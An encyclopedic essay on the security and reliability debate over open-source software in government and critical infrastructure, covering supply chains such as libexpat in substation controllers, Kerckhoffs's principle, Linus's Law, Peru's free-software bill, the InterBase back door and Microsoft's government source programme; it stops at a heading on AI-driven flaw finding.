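# Open-source software in critical government and infrastructure systems: the debate over security and reliability

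## What open-source software is and how it enters critical systems

Open-source software is software whose source code is public under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. Governments, armed forces, hospitals and utilities run a lot of it, sometimes by choice and sometimes because it came inside a product they bought. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks, says on its page *Open Source Security* that open-source software is "widely used across the federal government and every critical infrastructure ...".

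People have disagreed for decades about whether critical systems should use open-source software. Advocates hold that public code lets more people find and repair flaws, and that it frees a government from dependence on one supplier. Critics answer that attackers read the same code, and that often nobody is obliged to repair it. Others think openness matters much less than careful, well-funded maintenance. AI systems that find software flaws quickly have reopened the argument, which now also covers AI models that anyone can download, though these are not quite software in the traditional sense.

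### Code, licences and flaws

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. A compiler translates that text into a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer executes. If a company ships only the compiled program, outsiders have to reverse-engineer it to learn how it works.

The licence sets out what a recipient may do with the code. With proprietary software, the owner controls its use and usually keeps the source code private. "Source-available" software falls between proprietary and open source, since anyone may read the code but the licence withholds some of the freedoms that open source guarantees. The difference matters to an agency that builds on a component, because owners can change the terms of later versions. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Report to the CISA Director* (2024) observed that commercially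 backed open-source vendors are increasingly moving to source-available licences.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, trace the history of the vocabulary to the 1950s, when computer users had direct access to source code. Proprietary software later became common, and in the 1980s the free software movement arose to oppose it and campaign for users' freedoms. "Open source" was a new label for the same practices, without the politics that put companies off. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, maintains the definition and approves licences. Some of these licences are "copyleft", meaning that anyone who redistributes the code, changed or not, must pass on the same rights. Others let a manufacturer use the code in a closed product without publishing any source code. Whatever the licence, the code normally comes "as is", without any warranty.

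A maintainer decides which changes enter an open-source project and publishes its releases. Almost every program needs other components, called dependencies, to work. These have dependencies of their own, so a single product can depend on the work of hundreds of maintainers its buyer has never heard of.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what its operator does not intend. One common kind is the integer overflow. A program calculates how much memory an incoming file will need, but the result is too large for the program to store, and the stored value wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little space and writes past the end of it, which may crash the machine or, in worse cases, let the sender of the file take control. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change that repairs the flaw, and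 it protects only the operators who install it. A back door is a hidden way into a system that someone put there deliberately.

### Three routes into a critical system

The most visible route is for an agency to install an open-source program itself. Masao Dahlgren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives military examples in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024). US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run operating systems derived from Linux, and F-16s fitted with AI run Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software across many machines. An agency can also buy open-source software from a company instead of taking it directly from the volunteers who write it. Red Hat, for example, sells Linux with promises of support. To the customer, Red Hat is the accountable producer, although it receives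 the underlying code with no such promises. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee pointed out that an agency that takes the code directly becomes the accountable producer itself, often without realising it.

Open-source code also arrives inside products that vendors sell as their own, such as firewalls and pump controllers, and buyers may not know what those products contain. The usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. Organisations that had SBOMs could quickly find the faulty logging component behind the Log4Shell emergency of 2021.

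In the third route, a government agency writes code for its own purposes and then publishes it, as CISA does with much of its software under what it calls an "open-by-default" policy.

The same component can enter an organisation by more than one route. The City of Munich scanned its machines for libexpat, a small library that reads XML, a text format for structured data, and found it on at least 2,700 Linux servers. Firefox, the city's standard browser, also uses libexpat, as does the proprietary firewall that protects the city's web applications.

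### From a substation to a single maintainer

The same library is also used in much heavier equipment, such as the RTU500, a family of controllers for electrical substations sold by the Swiss-based manufacturer Hitachi Energy. Engineers call computers that control physical equipment operational technology. Hitachi Energy's *Remote Terminal Units* describes the RTU500 as carrying information from the physical grid to the operator's control system, and lists pumping stations and water reservoirs among its other uses.

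Some of the open-source components in Hitachi Energy's RTU500 controllers are publicly known because security advisories reported flaws in them. CISA's September 2025 advisory, *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series*, lists libexpat, an XML library, in the parts of the controller that handle IEC 61850, the standard substation devices use to exchange data. Another XML library, libxml, supports the controller's web server, and OpenLDAP, an open-source directory program, helps manage user accounts. An earlier CISA advisory reported OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the same product family. The trade publication SecurityWeek counted more than 30 vulnerabilities in an earlier batch of six advisories on the company's products, the vast majority of them in third-party open-source components. That count is good evidence of how much open-source code the products contain but weaker evidence of its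 quality, because outsiders can examine open-source components far more easily than Hitachi's own code.

The programmer James Clark started the libexpat library in 1997. Its licence is permissive, so Hitachi may build it into closed firmware, the software installed in a device, without publishing anything or paying anyone. In March 2026, the project's own description, *Expat, Release 2.7.5*, opened with a warning that the project was "understaffed and without funding".

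A single repair can be followed down the chain. On 31 January 2026 the library's maintainer published fixes for two vulnerabilities (Sebastian Pipping, 2026, *libexpat 2.7.4 fixes CVE-2026-24515 and CVE-2026-25210*). One was an integer overflow of the sort described above, and the other was found through AI, according to the release notes for version 2.7.4. On 26 May, 115 days after the fixes, Hitachi Energy published a notice that both flaws affected the RTU500. CISA republished the notice on 4 June, listing the sectors concerned as energy, water and dams and the area of use as "worldwide" (copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre). On 8 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed the warning on to operators in Canada. Each operator then had to install new firmware, and the repaired version for one older firmware line was not yet ready.

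The risk was limited. The two flaws matter only where the operator has switched on the IEC 61850 functions. To use the libexpat flaws in the 2025 advisory, an attacker would have needed an authorised account on the device, and CISA knew of no attacks aimed at them. But the device depends, through a long supply chain, on a project with little time for maintenance. For much of the past ten years, Pipping had maintained libexpat in the time left over from a regular job, chores and a social life. In June 2026 Pipping released fixes for 13 more vulnerabilities, several of which other volunteers had helped to find or fix. The release announcement, *Expat 2.8.2 released, fixes 13 vulnerabilities*, said that the project was on "security vacation" and would accept no new vulnerability reports until 1 August.

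The vacation ended on that date as planned, and Pipping then started up to six months of paid work on the library. The City of Munich funds the work, though the employment contract is with an organisation called digital@M. Power companies that have never dealt with the city also depend on the work. Pipping wrote in *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich for up to 6 months* (2026) that five known vulnerabilities were still unfixed at the start. By the end of that month, version 2.8.4 had fixed four of them.

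### How much of the code is open source

The percentages cited in official papers tend to come from companies that sell tools for managing open-source code. CISA's advisory committee wrote that 80 to 90 per cent of modern applications are open source in origin or include open-source components, a figure it took from a report by Sonatype, one such company. In 2023, CISA itself noted that open-source software appears in nearly all the codebases studied. SecurityWeek reported that this finding came from Synopsys, which then owned Black Duck, another such vendor.

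The most recent figure comes from Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), which examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 and found open-source components in 98 per cent of them. The average application held 1,180 such components, up from 911 a year earlier. Black Duck's auditors search more thoroughly than most. They read the lists of dependencies that programmers declare, but also match fragments of code against a large database and analyse compiled files. About 16 per cent of the components were found only through these additional checks, so an organisation that relied on declared lists would miss them.

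The sample, though, consists of codebases that clients submitted for mergers, regulatory compliance or internal risk reviews. Enterprise software firms supplied 415 of the 947 codebases, and the study is not a survey of government systems. The 98 per cent figure counts every codebase with at least one open-source component, so it does not measure what share of the code is open source.

Fortress Information Security, which sells supply-chain security to utilities, studied infrastructure more directly. Starting in 2022, it looked at roughly 900 kinds of software that power companies use, including both office systems and operational technology. According to POWER, an industry magazine, the researchers extracted 392 files, built 224 SBOMs from them and reviewed 7,918 components. They deliberately looked mostly at open-source code, so the study cannot show how common such code is. They also built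 the SBOMs from finished products, and CISA's advisory committee warned that SBOMs made that way often miss components. A later and larger Fortress study, *Examining dependency trends and threat pathways to bolster software resilience*, covered 2,233 products from 243 vendors and traced 82 per cent of the critical vulnerabilities to 20 components. That concentration is striking if it holds up, but Fortress has an obvious interest in the finding.

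Public bodies have produced much less data. Munich directly measured its own machines, but its count of 2,700 servers covers only one software library in one city. One of the four goals in CISA's (2023) roadmap for open-source security was to understand how prevalent the key open-source dependencies are, which suggests that the agency did not yet know. It is safe to assume that almost any modern system contains open-source code, but none of these studies measured how much of the code in a ministry or a power grid is open.

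### Security, reliability and three separate decisions

Security is a system's ability to resist an adversary, and reliability is its ability to work correctly over time, whether or not anyone is trying to interfere. The two can overlap. If a user loads a maliciously built XML file into an RTU500, the controller may reboot, and for the engineer on duty that is an outage much like one from a failing power supply. But a controller may also run for ten years without a fault while holding a dozen known vulnerabilities, so years of smooth running are poor evidence that a system would withstand an attack. Nor is a count of vulnerabilities good evidence of how often a system fails, since a fully patched server may crash every week. Security fixes can sometimes make a system less reliable, because new firmware changes a device that was working. CISA reminds operators to analyse the likely impact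 before they deploy any defensive measure.

Arguments about openness also conflate decisions that different people make. One is whether an agency or utility should run open-source software. The code is public either way, so the choice affects only the exposure of that organization and those who rely on it. Another is whether a government should publish code it has written. Publication gives outsiders something they did not have before, and nobody can reliably take it back.

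The company that trains an AI model usually decides whether to release its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer often withholds the training data and training code.

Official documents sometimes treat open-source software and open-weight AI models as one issue. CISA, for example, gave its advisory committee a single list of questions that covered both how federal agencies should use and contribute to open-source software and how to protect the public from misuse of AI models with widely available weights. Paris and colleagues give two reasons to keep the issues separate. First, weights are produced from both code and data, so someone who has the code and weights but not the training data and documentation cannot fully exercise the freedoms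 to study and modify that an open-source licence is meant to secure. Second, misuse by strangers is a central worry about open models but a much smaller one about traditional software. A person can consistently support using Linux on warships, oppose publishing the code of a tax system, and be undecided about releasing model weights.

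## The case that open code is safer: inspection, repair and independence

The argument for open code is older than software. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published two articles on military cryptography that set out six requirements for a cipher. Armies wanted to send secret messages by telegraph, and had to expect that the enemy would sometimes capture their equipment and instructions. Kerckhoffs's second requirement, as translated in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, was that the method "must not need to be kept secret". All the secrecy should lie in the key, a short piece of information that sender and receiver share. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the method means new equipment and new training for everybody. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the rule as "The enemy knows the system."

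In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers as "open design", one of eight principles they recommended for protecting information on shared machines. They wrote that protection should depend on keys and passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many people can then review the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough. They added that nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. In a footnote they acknowledged that people used to military security often disagreed. These critics accepted that a mechanism should survive exposure, but some would still keep it secret because secrecy makes an attack harder and raises the attacker's risk of detection.

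### From a known design to published code

The dissenters had a point, since neither rule requires publication. Petitcolas, a security researcher who has put Kerckhoffs's articles online, observes that the method need not be public, but its designers have to treat it as public while they create it. A company could therefore follow Kerckhoffs's rule fully without showing its code to outsiders.

Kerckhoffs's rule also applies less well to code than to ciphers. It works when the designers know what has to stay secret and can put all of it in the key, but nobody knows where a program's undiscovered flaws are, so nobody can isolate them in that way. The integer overflow in libexpat was an accident, and anyone who read the public source carefully enough, friend or enemy, could find it. Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, contrasts a military base, which nobody expects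 to reveal where its booby traps are, with software, whose developer often has to reveal a great deal before other people will trust the code and know how to operate it.

To argue from Kerckhoffs's principle that code should be published, advocates have to show that secrecy adds little security, that outsiders will find flaws the owner missed, and that repairs will reach users before attackers gain much from the flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about wide distribution supports the first claim for a program on millions of machines, because anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. It gives much less support for a program that runs only on one ministry's servers, because outsiders don't have even the compiled version.

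### Many readers, and the right ones

The best-known claim about outsiders is Linus's Law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond set out in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). It is named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who released new versions constantly and took corrections from anyone. Raymond contrasted this noisy, public development with software that a small group builds in seclusion, like a cathedral. In his longer, more careful version of the law, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone, given enough testers and co-developers.

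Raymond also explained why this should work. Each user strains a program in slightly different ways, and each programmer brings different tools and ways of thinking, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for the next. People can hunt for bugs with little coordination, so adding more of them creates little extra work. Contributors also select themselves, since only someone who uses the program and has learned how it works is likely to send in a plausible repair. Torvalds corrected the first wording of the law, in which the same person saw the problem and solved it. In his experience, one person usually finds a bug and another understands it, and finding it is harder.

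Raymond's evidence was the stability of Linux and the success of fetchmail, an email program he developed in the same style as a deliberate test. These are only two successful projects, and Raymond ran one of them himself. Researchers have since tested the claim on larger samples. Even if it is right about bugs in general, it does not necessarily hold for vulnerabilities, because users notice when they hit an ordinary bug but rarely come across a security hole in their daily work.

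The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued in *Crypto-Gram* that security code should be open because code that works is not necessarily secure. Two encryption algorithms can both run perfectly, he pointed out, while one is secure and the other is worthless. Only experts can tell them apart, and they need years to do it, because ordinary testing does not reveal the difference. At the time, the US government was choosing a new encryption standard from five public candidates. Schneier expected the world's best cryptographers to spend thousands of hours examining them, which was more scrutiny than any company could afford.

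For contrast, Schneier described PPTP, a system for private connections that Microsoft had designed internally and shipped in Windows. Microsoft had invented its own methods for authentication, key generation and other functions. When it eventually published the details, Schneier's company found serious flaws in all of these methods, and Microsoft's repairs improved the system but left it flawed. Meanwhile, a committee had been designing a rival system, IPSec, in public since 1992, and it had held up well. The comparison shows that bad security can pass for good for a long time when outsiders cannot inspect it. It does not separate openness from skill, however, since better cryptographers working in secret might have produced a better PPTP.

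Schneier argued that open code becomes safer only if people actually review it and someone promptly fixes the flaws they find. Security researchers are busy and choose what interests them, and Schneier claimed he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. He saw no reason to think open code is more secure than proprietary code when it is first written. The advantage develops as people find and repair flaws, so a neglected project may never gain it. Encryption standards are about the most favourable case for outside review, because a cryptographer who breaks one can publish a paper about it, while a careful review of an XML library brings much less recognition.

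### What a state can do with the source

Governments have further reasons to want source code, and the Peruvian congressman Edgar Villanueva gave one of the fullest statements of them. In 2002 Villanueva was sponsoring a bill that would have required state bodies to use free software, meaning roughly what others call open source. Microsoft's general manager in Peru, Juan Alberto González, wrote to object. Villanueva's reply of 8 April, which appears in full in the Open Source Initiative's *Peru answers MS FUD* (2009), answered the objections one by one. ("FUD" stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt".)

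Villanueva argued first that national security requires systems "without elements which allow control from a distance" or leak information to third parties. To verify this, the state, its citizens and independent experts around the world must all be able to inspect the code. Customers who cannot inspect it have to trust the vendor's promise that the product contains no such elements. Some proprietary licences also forbade customers to disclose the security flaws they found.

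According to Villanueva, Peruvian technicians who supported foreign proprietary products could not fix bugs in them, however skilled they were, because they did not have the source code. He also argued that the permanence of public records should not depend on a supplier's goodwill. Software companies stopped supporting old versions when it suited them, and customers whose files were in a proprietary format had little choice but to buy the new version. A government that has the source code can maintain a system itself or hire another firm to do so.

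González had also raised the question of guarantees. Villanueva answered that Microsoft itself licensed its programs "AS IS" and in most cases promised no more than a replacement disk. He asked what compensation the company would pay if an attacker got into crucial state systems through a flaw that Microsoft had failed to fix.

The letter also contains a democratic argument, largely separate from security. The state holds information that citizens are obliged to give it, and they have a right to know how it counts their votes and calculates their taxes. Because the state uses software to do both, Villanueva concluded that citizens have a right to read the code.

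Villanueva called it "well known" that free software has fewer bugs and that people fix them faster, but he gave no figures. The argument that nobody can prove proprietary software more secure without opening it to inspection is stronger, but it shows only that buyers cannot check the product's security. The product may still be good. Villanueva also wrote that he knew of no public body that had abandoned free software for proprietary, but a few paragraphs later he agreed that Mexico had done so with its schools network. He explained that the Mexican authorities had adopted free software to save on licences, had cut the software budget and had sent the schools a CD-ROM. He concluded that a government needs a proper migration plan and the money to carry it out. That lesson is sensible, but in drawing it he also admitted that the licence alone achieves little.

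The arguments also depend on different licence rights. A government that only wants to inspect code could ask the vendor to let its engineers read it in confidence, without making it public. To repair the software and keep it running, the government needs the right to change and use it without anybody's permission. An open-source licence grants these rights to everyone in advance, and a vendor cannot withdraw them when it leaves the country or goes bankrupt. The government would still need engineers who understand the code, which a licence cannot provide.

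Webster (2002) reported in *Wired* that the US ambassador had written to the president of the Peruvian Congress to express dismay at the bill, and that Villanueva considered the letter "overt pressure" from the United States and Microsoft.

Dependence on American suppliers has since become a concern in Europe. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein gave digital sovereignty, or control over its own systems and data, as a main reason for leaving Microsoft's office products. In October 2025 its government announced that it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook to the open-source programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. By that December nearly 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration had changed to LibreOffice, an open-source office suite. Many of the others still relied on specialised programs that work only with Word or Excel, a dependence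 much like the one Villanueva had described. These figures are a fair measure of how far the state has reduced its reliance on Microsoft, but they do not measure whether its systems have become harder to break into.

### A hypothetical ban at the Pentagon

By then, the US Defense Department had discovered how much it already relied on open source. *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) reports a two-week email survey by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the Defense Information Systems Agency. The survey found 115 programs and 251 examples of their use. The true number of uses was far higher. For instance, the survey recorded only nine examples for GCC, a compiler so common that MITRE thought the real total was hundreds or thousands of times larger.

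To assess the software's value, MITRE asked what would happen if the department banned it. It concluded that many groups responsible for defending networks would suffer "immediate, broad, and strongly negative impacts". They would lose OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and tools for detecting intrusions and finding weak points, while attackers would keep using the same tools. They would also have to wait for a vendor to respond to a new kind of attack instead of quickly changing the software themselves. A strictly enforced ban might shut down many or most of the department's web services, at least temporarily. MITRE instead recommended an official list of approved open-source programs and wider use of them, so that a single flaw in one dominant product could not disable every system.

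This is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on open source in 2003, but weaker evidence that open source was safer, because a sudden ban on any widely used software, including Windows, would have caused havoc. MITRE also expected security to improve gradually under a ban after the initial damage, as proprietary vendors fixed flaws that the open-source products had never had. MITRE measured none of these effects. It reasoned from examples that respondents had sent in, and called its chart of the consequences "notional".

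MITRE also found that most of the department's users ran the programs unmodified and in most cases never looked at the source. Most of them therefore benefited from inspection only if somebody else did it. Some parts of the government took on that work. The National Security Agency, for example, sponsored SELinux, a version of Linux with stricter security controls.

### The password in InterBase

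The favourite example among advocates of open code is InterBase, a database program that Borland sold for years as a closed product. Its users included Boeing, Nokia, Motorola and the Boston Stock Exchange. Borland's engineers had decided to keep users' names and passwords in an ordinary database, which InterBase had to open before it could check anyone's password. In 1994 they solved this by writing a permanent account into the program, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". Starkey, who had founded InterBase but left before the change, later described the design in a message to other developers. The account was a shortcut, with no sign of sabotage, but it worked as a back door in every copy shipped from then on.

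Customers could not delete the account or change its password. The CERT Coordination Center's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001) warned that anyone who could reach the database over a network could alter anything in it and plant hostile programs there. If InterBase ran with full administrator rights, the intruder could overwrite any file on the machine.

Borland published the source code of its database in July 2000. Frank Schlottmann-Gödde was a programmer on Firebird, an open-source project based on that code, and on 18 December he found a back-door account in it, according to *Security hole found in Borland database* (Shankland, 2001). The back door had been in the closed product for more than six years and was found about five months after the source was released.

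The repair also supports the argument. The Firebird developers fixed their own version without waiting for Borland, and Starkey wrote a free program that patched older versions. Borland produced its own fix, but warned customers that installing anyone else's would void their warranty. It had not told the CERT Coordination Center what it had changed. In *Politically Correct Backdoor*, Starkey (2001) argued that unless Borland published the changes or let a reputable third party inspect them, its new binaries "must be considered suspect". Customers who no longer trusted the company could read Firebird's fix, but had to take Borland's on trust.

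The InterBase case clearly shows that closed code can hide a serious back door from large, competent customers for years, and that publishing the code can expose it. But it is a single case, and people remember it because someone found the password. Nobody can count the back doors still unnoticed in open or closed programs, so we cannot infer from InterBase how often publication exposes them or how long it usually takes.

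The InterBase case does not show that the source code was needed to find the password. The CERT Coordination Center noted that the password was also easy to find in the compiled program, where it was stored in plain text. Anyone who looked could have found it at any time after 1994, and someone may have. The centre had received no reports of attacks when it issued its warning, but an intruder who logs in with a valid password leaves little sign of an attack. For five months after the source code was published, a hostile reader also had the same chance to find the password as Schlottmann-Gödde. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, recorded that people began scanning the internet for vulnerable machines within days of the news. He expected many copies to stay unpatched for years.

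Schneier concluded that open source helps security "sometimes". The discovery of the password met both of the conditions he had set in 1999. Schlottmann-Gödde belonged to a project that had adopted the code and planned to release its own version, which provided a reason to read it and colleagues ready to fix any problems. If Borland had published the source and nobody had adopted it, the password might have stayed in the code even though anyone could have read it.

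## The case that open code is a liability: help to attackers and no one answerable

Critics of open code can also cite the InterBase case in their favor, since publishing the source revealed the password to anyone who looked. They argue that public source code saves attackers work and that critical systems are safer when few people know how they operate. They also argue that nobody has a duty to repair open-source code when it fails.

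### What secrecy costs an attacker

An attacker who has the source code can search for mistakes by going straight to the risky places, such as every line that calculates how much memory to reserve. Otherwise, the attacker must first get a copy of the program, turn its machine instructions back into something readable, and work out what each part does without the names and comments that programmers leave in their code.

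Attackers also have an easier goal than defenders. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, complained in an October 2003 interview that a hacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the company has to keep every hacker out (*Remarks by Steve Ballmer, CEO, Microsoft Corporation*, 2003). He was talking about Microsoft's own closed products, so defenders face this imbalance whether or not the code is open, and openness matters here only if it changes an attacker's chance of success.

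Suppose a hypothetical program has 50 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If secrecy halves the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, the figure drops to about 40 per cent. But it drops by almost exactly as much if the code is public and friendly readers remove half of the flaws. Secrecy does reduce the risk in this example, and the dispute is over whether it does so by more than the repairs it prevents would.

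Some opponents of secrecy concede that hiding a system's workings helps protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call this idea "in a technical sense *correct*". If designers build in the best protections available and then keep the design secret, attackers must first work out how the system operates. The three researchers reject security through obscurity, meaning reliance on secrecy as the main protection, because it is risky and gives owners false confidence. They also argue that decades of experience show that closed design tends to produce weaker systems. Schneier, in *Open-Source Software Feels Insecure* (2011), went further and denied that keeping source code private makes vulnerabilities harder to find. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because reverse-engineering takes extra steps, though the difference may be small for a skilled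 and patient attacker.

In May 2002, nine states and the District of Columbia wanted a court to make Microsoft give competitors technical details of how Windows communicates with other programs, though not release Windows under an open-source licence. According to Carlson's *Allchin* (2002), a report in the trade paper eWeek, Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, testified that such disclosure could damage national security, since American forces in Afghanistan used Windows. Allchin then admitted that one protocol, part of a feature called Message Queuing, contained a coding mistake so serious that publishing the protocol would endanger the companies using it. CRN's *Allchin Takes the Stand* adds that Microsoft was already correcting the mistake, and that Allchin compared disclosure to hanging your house keys outside the front door and telling everyone where they are.

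This is a good argument for keeping quiet about a flaw while someone repairs it, and few people on the open side would disagree. Hall and colleagues describe the usual practice among security researchers, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay, and open-source projects work this way too. The argument is much weaker as a case for permanent secrecy, because until the repair arrived, customers were running a dangerous feature without knowing it, and anyone who found the flaw independently could have exploited it.

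### Fewer people who know

Allchin was defending a product that anyone could buy. The argument for restricting knowledge applies better to a weapon or a one-off control system, which may exist in only a handful of guarded copies. An attacker who cannot obtain a copy has to probe the real system and risks being noticed. Every extra person who knows how the system works is also someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or hack.

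But a rule that keeps spies from seeing the code also excludes most of the people who might have spotted a mistake. The design has to stay secret for as long as the system is in service, perhaps for decades, while staff and contractors come and go. If a weapon runs on Linux, much of how it works is already public. A defence ministry that wants to keep its systems' workings secret therefore has to avoid open-source components altogether or accept that only the code written specially for it will be secret.

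Dan O'Dowd, the founder and chief executive of Green Hills Software, wanted the Pentagon to avoid Linux. His Californian company sells INTEGRITY, a proprietary operating system for embedded computers, and competes with suppliers of Linux. On 8 April 2004 he told a defence industry forum that the way Linux is developed "violates every principle of security". Much of the speech concerned foreign contributors who might plant hostile code. His company's announcement of the speech, *Using Linux Software in Defense Systems Violates Every Principle of Security* (2004), named the army's Future Combat System and the military's planned global network among the projects at risk. O'Dowd also cited MITRE's survey as evidence of how widespread the danger was, although MITRE had recommended wider use of open source.

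O'Dowd followed the speech with a series of white papers, and his argument about attackers is clearest in the fifth, which Green Hills Software (2004) released in May. If "juvenile delinquents" could find and exploit flaws in Linux in their spare time, he reasoned, foreign intelligence services could do it easily. Unlike the delinquents, they would keep quiet and install a back door so that a later patch did not shut them out. He took the claim by Linux's supporters that its patches were easy to install as an admission that it needed many. He concluded that defence systems should run software that never needs patching, and offered INTEGRITY as an example.

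The point about patches is serious because a patch fixes a vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already exploited it, and a spy has strong reason to act early and leave no trace. But the same is true of any software that needs frequent repair, as Windows did.

Rivals accused O'Dowd of spreading fear to sell his own product, but two academics with no operating system to sell took him more seriously. Murray (2004) reported in the engineers' newspaper *EE Times* that Eugene Spafford of Purdue University would be "scared to death" to be near a power plant or military aircraft that used a general-purpose system such as Linux for its most safety-critical controls. Spafford thought the many people who read Linux's code might miss a subtle flaw because they lacked the training or motivation to look for the right problems. Cynthia Irvine of the Naval Postgraduate School said nobody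 could show that Linux contained no deliberately hidden code.

Spafford and Irvine, however, both wanted what engineers call high assurance, meaning software whose makers can show, by rigorous methods, that it does what it should and nothing else. They were not asking for closed code, and Spafford said that the proprietary systems Windows and Solaris should not be in these applications either. O'Dowd appealed to the same idea when he invoked Evaluation Assurance Level 7, the top grade in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of computer products. His April announcement said only that operating systems "designed to meet" that level were available, not that any had passed. LinuxDevices' *LynuxWorks blasts GHS 'FUD'* (2004) reported that LynuxWorks, one of the Linux suppliers he had criticised, disputed that open systems were inherently ineligible for the grade.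 LynuxWorks was right on that point, because a mathematical proof about a program is just as valid when the program is public. O'Dowd had a reasonable case against putting a large, fast-changing operating system in charge of a weapon, but it was not really a case against open source.

### Who owes the repair

Microsoft's campaign against open source began with concerns about intellectual property and how software companies make money. These took up most of Mundie's 2001 speech, *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President*. Mundie mentioned security in only half a sentence, saying that open source had "inherent security risks" without explaining what they were. He also listed better debugging among the benefits of open source.

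In an October 2003 interview, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said that Linux had no roadmap and that there was "nobody to hold accountable" for its security problems. Microsoft's customers, by contrast, knew where to send their complaints. Ballmer saw no reason why code from unknown volunteers should be better than code from paid professionals who followed a testing process, though he did not claim it was necessarily worse.

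He also said that in their first 150 days on sale, Windows 2000 had 17 critical vulnerabilities and Windows Server 2003 had four, while Red Hat 6, a version of Linux, had "five to ten times" as many as Microsoft was showing. The improvement between the two Windows releases is creditable, but the comparison with Red Hat is much weaker. Ballmer gave no actual count for Red Hat 6, which dated from 1999, and a Linux distribution bundles many separate programs, so its list of flaws covers far more than an operating system.

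The argument about accountability doesn't depend on those figures. A contract can oblige a supplier to test each patch on the customer's equipment, answer calls at night and keep repairing an old version for ten years, but an open-source licence doesn't oblige the author to do any of this. When the libexpat project stopped taking vulnerability reports for part of the summer of 2026, Pipping wasn't breaking any promise to the power companies that relied on it. For an engineer who has to keep a substation running, this lack of obligation is a real defect, however good the code is.

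Paying for proprietary software does not automatically buy those promises either. Villanueva pointed out in 2002 that Microsoft sold its programs "as is". When Ballmer asked a conference in 2004 who would "stand behind open source", the technology site OSNews replied that Microsoft's own click-through agreements disclaimed responsibility for any damage its software might do. The one firm legal commitment Ballmer mentioned in 2003 was intellectual property indemnity, which protects a customer if somebody else claims to own the code but does not cover losses from a break-in. Otherwise, the accountability he described was commercial, since an unhappy customer can complain or take its business elsewhere. That pressure works only if the customer is able to leave, and Schleswig-Holstein's experience with Word and Excel shows how hard leaving can be.

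A buyer can also make someone answerable for open code. Red Hat sells that service, Hitachi Energy has to answer to its customers for the libraries inside its controllers, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these duties law. An opinion article on DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, takes roughly this position. Its author, who claims to be a "huge proponent" of open source, says that armed forces cannot deploy it without vetting and accountability. The accountability argument is therefore strong against an agency that downloads a component without planning to maintain it, but much weaker against one that pays a competent firm to maintain the same component.

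### Source code for governments only

A vendor can compromise between publishing its code and hiding it by showing the source to governments under conditions. Microsoft announced its Government Security Program in January 2003, eight months after Allchin's testimony. NATO had already signed up, as had Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for the federal agency that handled government communications and signals intelligence. The director of Atlas said in the announcement (Microsoft, 2003) that the lack of access to source code had limited the Russian authorities' desire to use the company's products. *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003), published by the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner, reported that many saw the offer as an attempt to slow the spread of open source among security-conscious agencies.

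More than 40 countries and international organisations, represented by over 100 agencies, now belong to the programme, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Membership is free. Members can read selected source code for products such as Windows and Office on a secure, read-only website, or visit a "Transparency Center" for between a day and two weeks. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* lists sites in the United States, Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. Visitors work on a private network with tools for searching source code and taking compiled programs apart, and may bring other tools if Microsoft approves them. They can examine how Windows generates the random numbers on which its encryption depends, and follow the process that turns source code into the finished product. They can also compare individual compiled files with the ones Microsoft ships, which is essential because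 clean source code proves little if the installed program was built from something else.

This partly meets Villanueva's demand that a state be able to check its software for hidden controls. Huawei accepted a comparable arrangement in Britain. But two weeks is a short time to examine tens of millions of lines of code, and each later update changes some of them. Read-only access also includes none of the repair rights that come with an open-source licence. Microsoft's *Program Overview* requires each member to be a national or federal agency that can sign on its government's behalf and protect confidential information, although a member may sponsor other agencies from its own country. Privately owned power companies and independent researchers do not qualify.

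The programme's choice of readers is a problem for the argument that fewer people should see the code. From the start, it gave access to an intelligence service, the kind of attacker that armed forces fear most, while excluding most of the outsiders who might have reported a flaw. Windows source code had already been shared widely by then. Mundie said in 2001 that more than 100 academic institutions in 23 countries held licences to it. Controlled inspection may well reassure a government about its supplier, but it is a poor way to keep code from a hostile state.

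### The argument since AI learned to find flaws

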